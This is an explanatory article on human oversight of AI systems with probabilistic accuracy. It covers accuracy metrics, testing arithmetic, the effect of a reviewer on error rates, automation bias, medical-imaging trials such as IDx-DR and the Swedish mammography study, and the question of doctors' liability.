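# Human oversight of AI systems whose outputs are only probabilistically accurate

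## What an accuracy rate shows, what a rule can demand and what a reviewer adds

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Many of the systems people now oversee are only probabilistically accurate. The developers of a program that reads X-rays or sorts legal documents may be able to measure how often it is right over thousands of cases, but they cannot promise that it is right about the next one. Lawmakers and safety engineers often want something firmer, such as a minimum score, performance no worse than a person's, reasonable care, or a correct result every time. Often they also require a human reviewer, hoping the reviewer will catch the system's mistakes. Whether a measured rate can satisfy a fixed requirement, and how much the reviewer contributes, depends on simple arithmetic and on more complicated facts about how people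 check things.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

A system's accuracy rate is the share of its outputs that are correct on a stated set of cases, and it may differ on other cases. For example, a program that reads 95% of one hospital's scans correctly may do worse on scans from another hospital's machines.

When the task is to find something, such as a tumour or a fraudulent payment, a system can miss what is there or flag something that is not. A single accuracy rate does not distinguish these errors, so two further measures are needed. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers and lawyers who search documents call recall, is the share of real cases that the system finds. Specificity is the share of all other cases that it correctly leaves alone.

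Suppose a screening program has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95%, and 1% of the people it screens have the disease. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and the program flags 95 of them and misses 5. It clears 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy people and flags the other 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. A doctor who hears "95%" and concludes that a flagged patient is 95% likely to be ill overestimates the probability about sixfold. The program is working as specified, but healthy people outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% error rate among the healthy produces more alarms than the 95% detection rate among the ill. If half the people screened were ill, 95% of the same program's alarms would be correct. At 1% prevalence, its negative results are very reliable, since only 5 of the 9,410 people it clears have the disease.

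A plain accuracy rate can also be misleadingly high when a disease is rare. In the example above, a program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate and would score higher than the one that finds 95 cancers in 100. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system answering "no" to everyone could score about as well as a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. They add that accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a needless referral the same weight. Whoever picks the measure therefore makes a moral judgment, perhaps without noticing, about how many needless referrals are acceptable to avoid missing one melanoma.

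Most such programs compute a score for each case and flag the case if the score passes a cut-off. If the developer lowers the cut-off, the program flags more sick people and more healthy people, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The same model can therefore have many pairs of sensitivity and specificity values. Human reviewers also have a cut-off that nobody sets for them.

### A repeatable answer can be wrong

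A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong. People easily mistake this consistency for reliability, perhaps because the most familiar deterministic machine, the pocket calculator, is also correct. An image classifier with fixed parameters is normally deterministic too. If it mislabels 5% of a set of scans, it will mislabel the same 5% when it is run on them again. The error rate describes results across different cases, so repeating one case doesn't reveal it.

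Chatbots usually vary more, since they choose their words partly at random. An engineer can switch that randomness off and get answers that repeat far more closely, but a wrong answer will then repeat too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are very costly, cites a result about a more demanding kind of consistency. Even a system that gives the same answer to every equivalent wording of a problem cannot avoid errors unless it can abstain. (Deferral, the passing of a doubtful case to a person, is one way to abstain.)

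A cut-off can likewise make an uncertain system look definite. In *Problems with Probability*, the law professors Casey and Niblett imagine a cyclist injured by a speeding car. Software reads a blurred licence plate and puts the chance that the car was Xavier's at 80%. A court that treats anything over 50% as proved will conclude that it was his. If the software's probabilities are sound, that conclusion will be wrong in one such case out of five. Whether the car was Xavier's is still a matter of fact.

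In Casey and Niblett's second example, the court knows that Xavier was driving and must decide whether he counts as an employee of the delivery company. A program trained on past rulings gives an 80% chance of "employee", meaning that courts would rule that way in 80 of 100 such cases. Casey and Niblett argue that this question has no correct answer and that the percentage measures how unsettled the law is. Rounding it up to "liable" would, they argue, change the law and therefore settlements. Parties who agree that a million-dollar claim has an 80% chance of success would currently settle for about $800,000. Under the rounding rule, they would settle for close to the full million, while a claim with a 20% chance would be worth nothing.

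Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare each output with, as there is when a system reads a licence plate. When a task is loosely defined and competent people disagree about the result, the "accuracy rate" may only measure how often the outputs match the labels chosen by whoever labelled the data.

### What a test can prove

Testers can only estimate a system's true accuracy rate from its score on a sample of cases. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with that score, given the sample size. If a system gets 95 of 100 cases right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. If it gets 950 of 1,000 right, the interval runs from about 93.5% to 96.3%, so testing ten times as many cases makes it only about three times narrower.

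This matters when someone sets an acceptance criterion, a score fixed before testing that a system must reach to be used. If the criterion is 90%, a system with a true rate of 89% could well score 95 out of 100 and pass. The developer therefore has to decide whether the score alone must meet the criterion or the whole interval must. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues list this among the choices a developer ought to write down.

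To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a small value p, a tester needs about 3/p independent trials without a failure. A system that fails at rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure, and the tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is very nearly 3/p when p is small. Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 failure-free trials, below one in a thousand about 3,000, and below one in a million about three million.

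The rule also works backwards: after n trials with no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, the surgeons Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in series of more than 30 keyhole operations. Fifty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 6%. Drug-safety staff apply the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). For office work, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an example where checking an AI system's drafts is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of them contain an error, and calculates that 352 drafts would have to be checked and found free of errors to justify stopping.

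These figures assume that the trials produce no failures. A single failure raises the number of trials required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or about 475 for the 1% target.

They also hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Tests tend to be weaker than they look because they don't fully meet these conditions. Running one scan 300 times through a deterministic classifier amounts to one trial, and 300 photographs of 30 patients are equivalent to somewhere between 30 and 300 independent trials. A guarantee for a subgroup also has to come from trials on that subgroup. If a system has no failures in 300 cases but only 60 of them came from people over eighty, the test has shown only that the failure rate for that group is below 5%, regardless of the overall result. Strictly speaking, a retrained model is a new system that has not yet been tested.

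### Four kinds of fixed requirement

A threshold requirement sets a score on a stated measure, and anyone who reaches that score meets the requirement, as with the pass mark in a school exam. An accuracy rate suits this kind of rule better than any other kind, provided that the rule specifies the measure, the cases and how to treat uncertainty. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which resembles a threshold requirement without a stated number.

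A comparison requirement demands that a system perform at least as well as the person or process it is measured against. For AI, the yardstick is usually a person. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a melanoma detector should match the average human or the best one, and they point out that the answer depends on the detector's job. A detector that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up should do better than dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner might acceptably do less well. Comparison also requires many test cases, because both accuracy rates are uncertain. If a program gets 95 of 100 cases right and doctors get 92 of another 100 right, the program's true rate could be about ten points higher than theirs or about four points lower.

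A duty of care concerns how carefully someone acted, so a wrong result does not by itself breach it. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and watches the road has met the duty even if a cyclist swerves under the wheels. Reading messages at the wheel is careless even when no accident follows. An accuracy rate matters only as evidence of whether someone took enough care. Relying on a tool's output without checking it is harder to defend if the tool is known to be wrong one time in five than if it is wrong one time in ten thousand.

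The last kind is a per-case duty, which every result has to satisfy, whatever the average. A shop assistant owes each customer the right change, and still owes ten pounds to a customer who was given ten pounds too little, even if 99.9% of the day's customers got the right amount. An accuracy rate can only predict how often somebody will break such a duty. A system that is 99% accurate has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent cases without a mistake. The number of breaches also grows with use. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals go up by half.

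### How a reviewer changes the error rate

When an AI system cannot meet a duty alone, the usual response is to add a person. In human-in-the-loop review, a person reviews or approves each output before it takes effect. In other arrangements, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can interrupt it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition that covers both. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when action is needed to reduce risk. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it prevents harm.

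Gaube and colleagues set out what an overseer needs in order to prevent harm. The relevant information must reach the overseer, who must notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, skill and practical means to act on it. Without these, the overseer is responsible for harm but cannot prevent it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can introduce errors of their own. This possibility is easy to forget, but it makes a large difference when calculating what a reviewer adds.

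Let e be the system's error rate. Let d be the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils by changing them to wrong ones. After review two groups of wrong outputs remain: the system's errors that the reviewer left standing, e(1 − d), and the right answers that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is their sum:

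e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The table shows the results when a hypothetical reviewer, who corrects 60% of errors and makes 2% of right answers wrong, checks 1,000 outputs from systems of increasing quality.

| System's error rate | Errors left standing | Right answers spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 18 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 4 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 20 | 2.0% |

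If the system errs 5% of the time, the reviewer reduces the number of mistakes, but by less than the 60% would suggest. If it errs 1% of the time, the same reviewer more than doubles them. The reviewer corrects as many answers as they spoil when the system's error rate e equals f/(d + f), where d is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and f is the share of right answers they spoil. For this reviewer, that rate is about 3.2%, and below it the organisation would make fewer mistakes without the reviewer. However accurate the system becomes, the final error rate with the reviewer never falls below f.

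Review of accurate systems can still be worthwhile. The formula treats all errors as equal, but a reviewer who corrects one fatal dose and introduces two clumsy sentences has done well. Reviewers may also make very few correct outputs wrong, particularly where they can check an answer against a source. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results in aggregate and has the system retrained or redesigned. The formula covers only real-time oversight, so it omits the fact that systemic oversight can lower e.

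Some measured values of d are lower than 60%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in them. With d at 30% and f still at 2%, review would raise a 5% error rate to 5.4%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers routed 122 questions to people because a model had low confidence in its answers. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted the model's wrong answer more often than not.

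A reviewer also has to correct the errors found. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in the main US food-assistance programme, treats finding an error and fixing it as separate steps, and a failed correction still takes up staff time. In its central case, AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and staff correct 80% of the real errors among those flags, so only 64% of detectable errors get fixed. Reviewing AI-flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate when staff corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, and 21 when they corrected all of them.

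One reason for a low d is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe it as over-reliance that can persist despite contradictory information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow a machine's recommendation that they should have rejected. Experiments with doctors who read scans alongside AI have measured automation bias.

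### Reviewers do not stay constant

The table assumes that d and f stay the same when e changes, but they probably do not. A reviewer is looking for the system's errors, and e is their prevalence. Many studies show that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the clearest evidence from a working clinic that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20%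 in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference was not statistically significant. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern matches controlled experiments on visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates that climb from 10% to 30–40% when researchers change only how common the target is.

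The usual explanation is that people can still distinguish targets as well as before, but demand more evidence before reporting one when targets are rare. They therefore miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. For a reviewer of AI output, d and f should both fall as the system improves. The lower f softens the result in the table, but not necessarily enough for the review to do more good than harm. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer whose d has dropped to 40% does more good than harm only by spoiling fewer than about one right answer in 250. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people began to demand more evidence when they learned after each case whether they had been right, and this shift shrank or vanished when they did not.

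Adding more reviewers can increase the number of missed cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. If each voter independently has a chance p of being right, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. Voting cancels out random mistakes, but these students tended to make the same mistake of calling cancerous cells healthy. In a later experiment on a medical labelling platform, researchers reduced misses by making half of the practice cases positive and asking people for a probability instead of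 a yes or no.

Even an unbiased reviewer would check less as the system improved, because checking takes time. Lijo models a worker who weighs the minutes spent checking a draft against the time lost if an error gets through. In the main example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to clean up if it escapes. When 10% of drafts are faulty, the worker's best choice is to check each one for about 12 minutes, which catches some 92% of the faults. When 2% are faulty, the best choice is about 4 minutes, which catches 58%. The better system makes the work faster, but the share of drafts that go out with an error is 0.85% in both cases. The share of faults caught, d, falls by about a third without any lapse of attention. This is a theoretical result, and the exact equality in escaped errors disappears if the assumptions about searching change, but the general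 direction seems hard to avoid. *Flow-by-Flow* reports a related finding by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the system errs a tenth as often as it does lets through ten times as many errors as one who knows the true rate, provided the worker still checks at all. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that were checking briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The reviewers were language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about people.

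An organisation can measure its own d and f. Evans and colleagues measured radiologists' miss rate by inserting cases with known answers into their ordinary work, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. They suggest that hospitals could make the method a routine audit. The same method could work for AI review, with planted errors used to measure d and planted right answers used to measure f. The 3/n rule applies to the reviewer as well, so a reviewer who spoils none of 100 planted right answers may still be spoiling up to 3% of right answers overall.

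## AI that reads medical images

Reading a medical image is one of the most clearly defined tasks that people give to AI. The question is often whether a patient has one particular disease, and expert readers or later tests can usually provide an answer to check the output against. A regulator and a manufacturer can therefore agree on a target score before running a trial to see whether the system reaches it.

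### A diagnosis without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that could give a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Fewer than half of people with diabetes had eye examinations as often as recommended, and the program was meant to let their regular doctor's office do the test on the spot.

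*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. In the first half of 2017, ten primary-care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the program after four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider stereo photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the stereo photographs by majority vote without seeing the program's output, and their grade counted as the correct answer. Because the manufacturer paid for the trial, an outside company locked the program beforehand and denied the manufacturer access to it and to the results until the data were final.

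The manufacturer had discussed the acceptance criteria with the FDA. They were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5% for disease that was "more than mild". Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had disease that severe, and the program found 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The organisers had recruited extra high-risk patients midway to get enough cases, and they used a statistical model to correct the specificity for this.

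| Measure | Rate the test had to rule out | Agreed target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The program missed 25 patients, most of whom had milder forms of the disease. Based on the photographs, 38 people had sight-threatening disease, and the program missed one. Of its 238 positive results, 65 were false alarms, so about 73% were correct.

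### What the interval ruled out

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the program exceeded its endpoints. Its measured sensitivity was above the 85% target, but the confidence interval starts at 81.8%, so the trial did not settle whether the true sensitivity exceeds 85%.

The organisers defined success in the formal test as ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly ruling out each. They used the higher rates of 85% and 82.5% to work out how many patients to enrol. The program passed on sensitivity because the bottom of the interval, 81.8%, is well above 75%. The specificity result was stronger, because the bottom of its interval, 88.3%, is above even the 82.5% used for planning.

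In a trial with 198 patients who had the disease, a measured sensitivity of about 81% would have been enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75%. A program with a true sensitivity of 84% would have shown a measured sensitivity above 85% in roughly one such trial out of three. To get the whole confidence interval above 85%, IDx-DR would have needed to detect the disease in about 180 of the 198 patients. At the sensitivity it achieved, the trial would have needed about a thousand patients with the disease.

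A stricter test might still not have been worth the delay of a much larger trial. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same grading scale. A program that finds 82% would be an improvement on those results.

Missing data are more of a worry. Forty participants had no completed grading from the reading centre. When the researchers assumed that the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity fell to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%), which is still above 75%, but the entire interval is now below 85%. Another 33 people got no diagnosis because the program rejected their images as too poor, and ten of them had the disease. Rejecting an image works like deferral, and it is safe only if somebody sends the patient to an eye specialist, as the FDA's conditions of use require.

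Measured sensitivity also depends on how the correct answer is determined. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same pictures that the program saw. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading system and 68% under another. A requirement of "85% sensitivity" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the grading system.

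### US rules and later products

The FDA created a new device category for IDx-DR, and the rule for that category sets no minimum performance level. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the text, which requires manufacturers to measure sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, each with a confidence interval. Manufacturers may not treat several images from one patient as independent without a good reason. They must also document beforehand how large a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This was still the rule in April 2026.

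The required accuracy is therefore set separately for each product. For AEYE-DS, a competing program that the FDA cleared in 2022, the criteria were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. The program scored 93.0% and 91.4% in a study of 531 people. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for a third program, EyeArt. The trials differed in their patients and reference gradings, so the scores can't be used to rank the products.

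A later version of IDx-DR, also cleared in 2022, had to meet a comparison requirement instead of a threshold. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that the manufacturer had to show the new version was substantially equivalent to the previous one, and did so by running it on data from the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7%, and the lower bound of the interval was again about 82%. The program is still on the market, and *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a 2026 review, gives its current name as LumineticsCore.

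### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this practice or screening in which AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

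A commercial program gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. About 90% of examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The program also supported the radiologists as they read. No woman got a result from the software alone, but the reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

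The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that this rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

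The trial tested whether the AI arrangement was non-inferior, meaning not worse than the standard by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the organisers had to rule out a ratio of 1.20 or more. The top of the confidence interval was 1.18, so the arrangement passed, though it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The result is compatible with AI-supported screening causing 18% more interval cancers, or about 32 more per 100,000 women, and with it preventing a third of them. The 12% fall reported in headlines is the middle of that range.

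A 20% margin makes more sense when weighed against saving nearly half of the radiologists' reading time, though it may seem large for cancer. When the trial's designers choose the margin, they decide how many extra late diagnoses to accept in exchange for that saving.

On the secondary measures, screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with ordinary double reading, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures need careful interpretation because the denominator includes only cancers that were eventually found. Per 1,000 women, screening found 6.4 cancers with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 8.0 and 6.8, although two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had nearly the same number of cancers. The surplus in the AI group must consist largely of cancers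 that would have surfaced later or would never have caused harm, and finding the second kind does not benefit the patient. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, leans towards the more favourable explanation, that the cancers would have surfaced later, because most of the additional ones were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

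The trial tested the sorting and the on-screen help together, so it does not show how much each contributed to the benefit. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, and the trial sent the examinations most likely to show cancer to two readers. The trial suggests that this is a good use of a scarce second reader. Other programmes have kept both readers and added the AI as a third. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study of this kind, in which a high enough AI score sent an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

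### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Experiments make it easier to study whether radiologists who see an AI's opinion can still recognise its mistakes, because the researchers know which opinions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

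The review rightly warns against applying these figures to a clinic. The "AI" was a set of answers prepared for the experiment. The first ten were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust it, and 30% of the rest were wrong. The experiment shows that experience only partly protects readers from being misled by wrong answers.

In a randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians looked for ruptures of a knee ligament on MRI scans and made far fewer errors with real AI software than without it. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability by a compliance consultant, takes that figure as a sign that human oversight was failing, but it is a share of the smaller number of errors made with AI.

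Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 87.2% alone and 96.4% with the AI. They made 290 errors in 8,000 assisted readings, compared with about 1,020 in the unassisted ones. In 132 of the 290, the AI was wrong and the clinician got the same scan right without it, which the researchers counted as automation bias. In another 833 cases, the clinician was wrong without the AI and right with it.

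Some of the 132 would probably have happened anyway, because people who read a difficult scan twice don't always give the same answer. But clinicians went wrong most often where the AI's output was least reliable, even though the screen showed its low confidence and the researchers had warned them about such cases. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

One remedy is to hide the AI's output when it is likely to do more harm than good. The knee researchers estimated the effect of hiding it for the 16 riskiest scans by substituting each clinician's unassisted answer. In this estimate, the readings in which the AI misled a clinician fell from 132 to 77, while those in which it corrected one fell only from 833 to 806. Total errors fell by just 8.6%, because clinicians also make mistakes on those scans unaided. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial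 intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the same idea, using separate models to choose which predictions to withhold, and reports that this can improve joint performance.

### When the pair beats either alone

A clinician may do better with AI than without it but still do worse than the AI alone, and many studies don't test for this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations of individual results.

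On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three sets of tasks that used the same design, two of which had opposite results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with AI 90%. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

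Those experiments ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. The successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction. The pattern barely changed, with human-AI combinations beating people alone by 0.53 and trailing the better of the two by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allow the second comparison. Results were better where people and AI divided the work between them. The Swedish trial divided the work this way, but it had no AI-only group, so it can only show that AI-supported reading improved on human reading.

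Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the pessimism comes partly from how researchers run their experiments. Only 10 of the 74 papers they re-examined from the 2024 meta-analysis told participants whether their answers had been right. When the AI's answers came with explanations and people got this feedback, the human–AI combination tended to outperform both the human alone and the AI alone, by 0.30, though with large uncertainty. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse than the better of the two, by 0.31. No study had experimentally varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. In screening, feedback may also make people more reluctant to report rare targets, as Caruso and colleagues describe.

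By the error-after-review formula, a pair beats the AI when people correct more of its answers than they spoil. The same sum works with the human's accuracy as the starting point. In the knee study, adding the share of answers corrected and subtracting the share spoiled gives:

- starting from the AI: 90.9% + 6.1% − 0.6% = 96.4%
- starting from the clinicians: 87.2% + 11.2% − 2.0% = 96.4%

In the study that Bauer cites as a failure of oversight, a clinician and the AI working together outperformed both the AI alone and the average clinician. Such pairs generally don't outperform the AI when it is better than the clinician, as it was here. A likely reason for the exception is that the clinicians could see the patient's history and physical examination results, while the AI had only the scan, so they could catch mistakes that the AI could not detect.

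*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out a formal theory of when a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. This can happen, even with some automation bias, if each corrects enough of the other's errors, which requires them to err on different cases. The rule for combining their answers must generally consider more than their overall accuracy. Always siding with the more accurate party, for instance, yields exactly that party's accuracy. In the seven clinical cases they analyse, Campagner and colleagues also find what they call a "dominance trap", where an AI is so much better than its users that they stop correcting it.

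In much of medical imaging, readers using AI seem to do little or no better than the AI alone. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports sensitivity of 83% for unaided readers, 88% for readers with AI and 89% for AI alone, with nearly equal specificity in all three groups. Only three studies measured readers with AI, too few to distinguish 88% from 89%.

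### Whether a doctor must follow the better reader

If a doctor misses an early cancer that an AI would have found, or overrules an AI that did find it, the patient might sue for negligence. The patient would have to show that the doctor breached the duty of care, and might argue that any careful doctor would have relied on the AI because it is more accurate. In *From Optional to Obligatory*, published by Oxford Law Blogs, the legal scholar Amelie Sophie Berz argues that an AI's statistical superiority alone does not create a duty to rely on it in English law.

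English courts judge care by weighing the size of a risk, the gravity of the harm, the cost of precautions and the usefulness of what the defendant was doing. Berz argues that a doctor usually cannot work out the size of the risk. A device's accuracy in tests may not hold for the doctor's own patients. The doctor also has to know whether the device is better than they are, and their skill may be well above or below the average in the trial. Berz adds that courts are wary of deciding individual cases on statistics, and in disputes about what caused an illness they look for a plausible explanation as well as a correlation. A duty to use an AI would therefore normally require information about its data, design and limits, and a duty to follow a particular output would require some way to check how the AI arrived at it.

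Berz supplies part of a fair reply to this. Individual doctors need not do the calculation, because a public body can do it for them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance to the English health service, has the resources to judge when a device is safe enough for ordinary care, and its guidance can set the legal standard. The European panel's support for AI-assisted mammography shows that professional opinion is beginning to shift in response to a trial. The gap between average skill and one doctor's skill is also less of a problem than it looks, because a hospital can measure a radiologist's miss rate with planted test cases.

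The demand for explanations is the weakest part of Berz's case. Doctors prescribe many drugs on trial evidence without fully knowing how they work, and explanations of AI outputs have a poor record as a safeguard. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by about nine points when the biased AI's predictions came with explanations.

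Berz nevertheless seems right to treat using an AI and following it as separate duties. In the knee study, a duty to look at the AI's diagnosis would have helped the average clinician a great deal, but a duty to follow it would have cut accuracy from 96.4% to the AI's 90.9%, because clinicians who departed from it were usually right. Following the AI would instead raise accuracy where it is much better than its users, as with the hotel reviews. The case for a duty to follow therefore depends on how users working with the AI perform compared with the AI alone, a comparison many studies leave out.

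For now, English law gives doctors room to follow or reject an AI's output. Under the 1957 *Bolam* case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, and opinion on most of these tools is still forming. That protection would be weaker for a doctor who, without looking at the scan, accepted an output marked as unreliable.

A manufacturer can also accept liability itself. The makers of IDx-DR do so by contract, in place of the clinicians who use it, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This arrangement suits a program whose results no clinician checks. In the European Union, a proposed directive on AI liability would have made it easier to prove what went wrong inside such systems, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national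 law by 9 December 2026, partly replaces it. Bauer explains that the revised directive lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption.

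## Drug manufacturing and Europe's draft rule against probabilistic models

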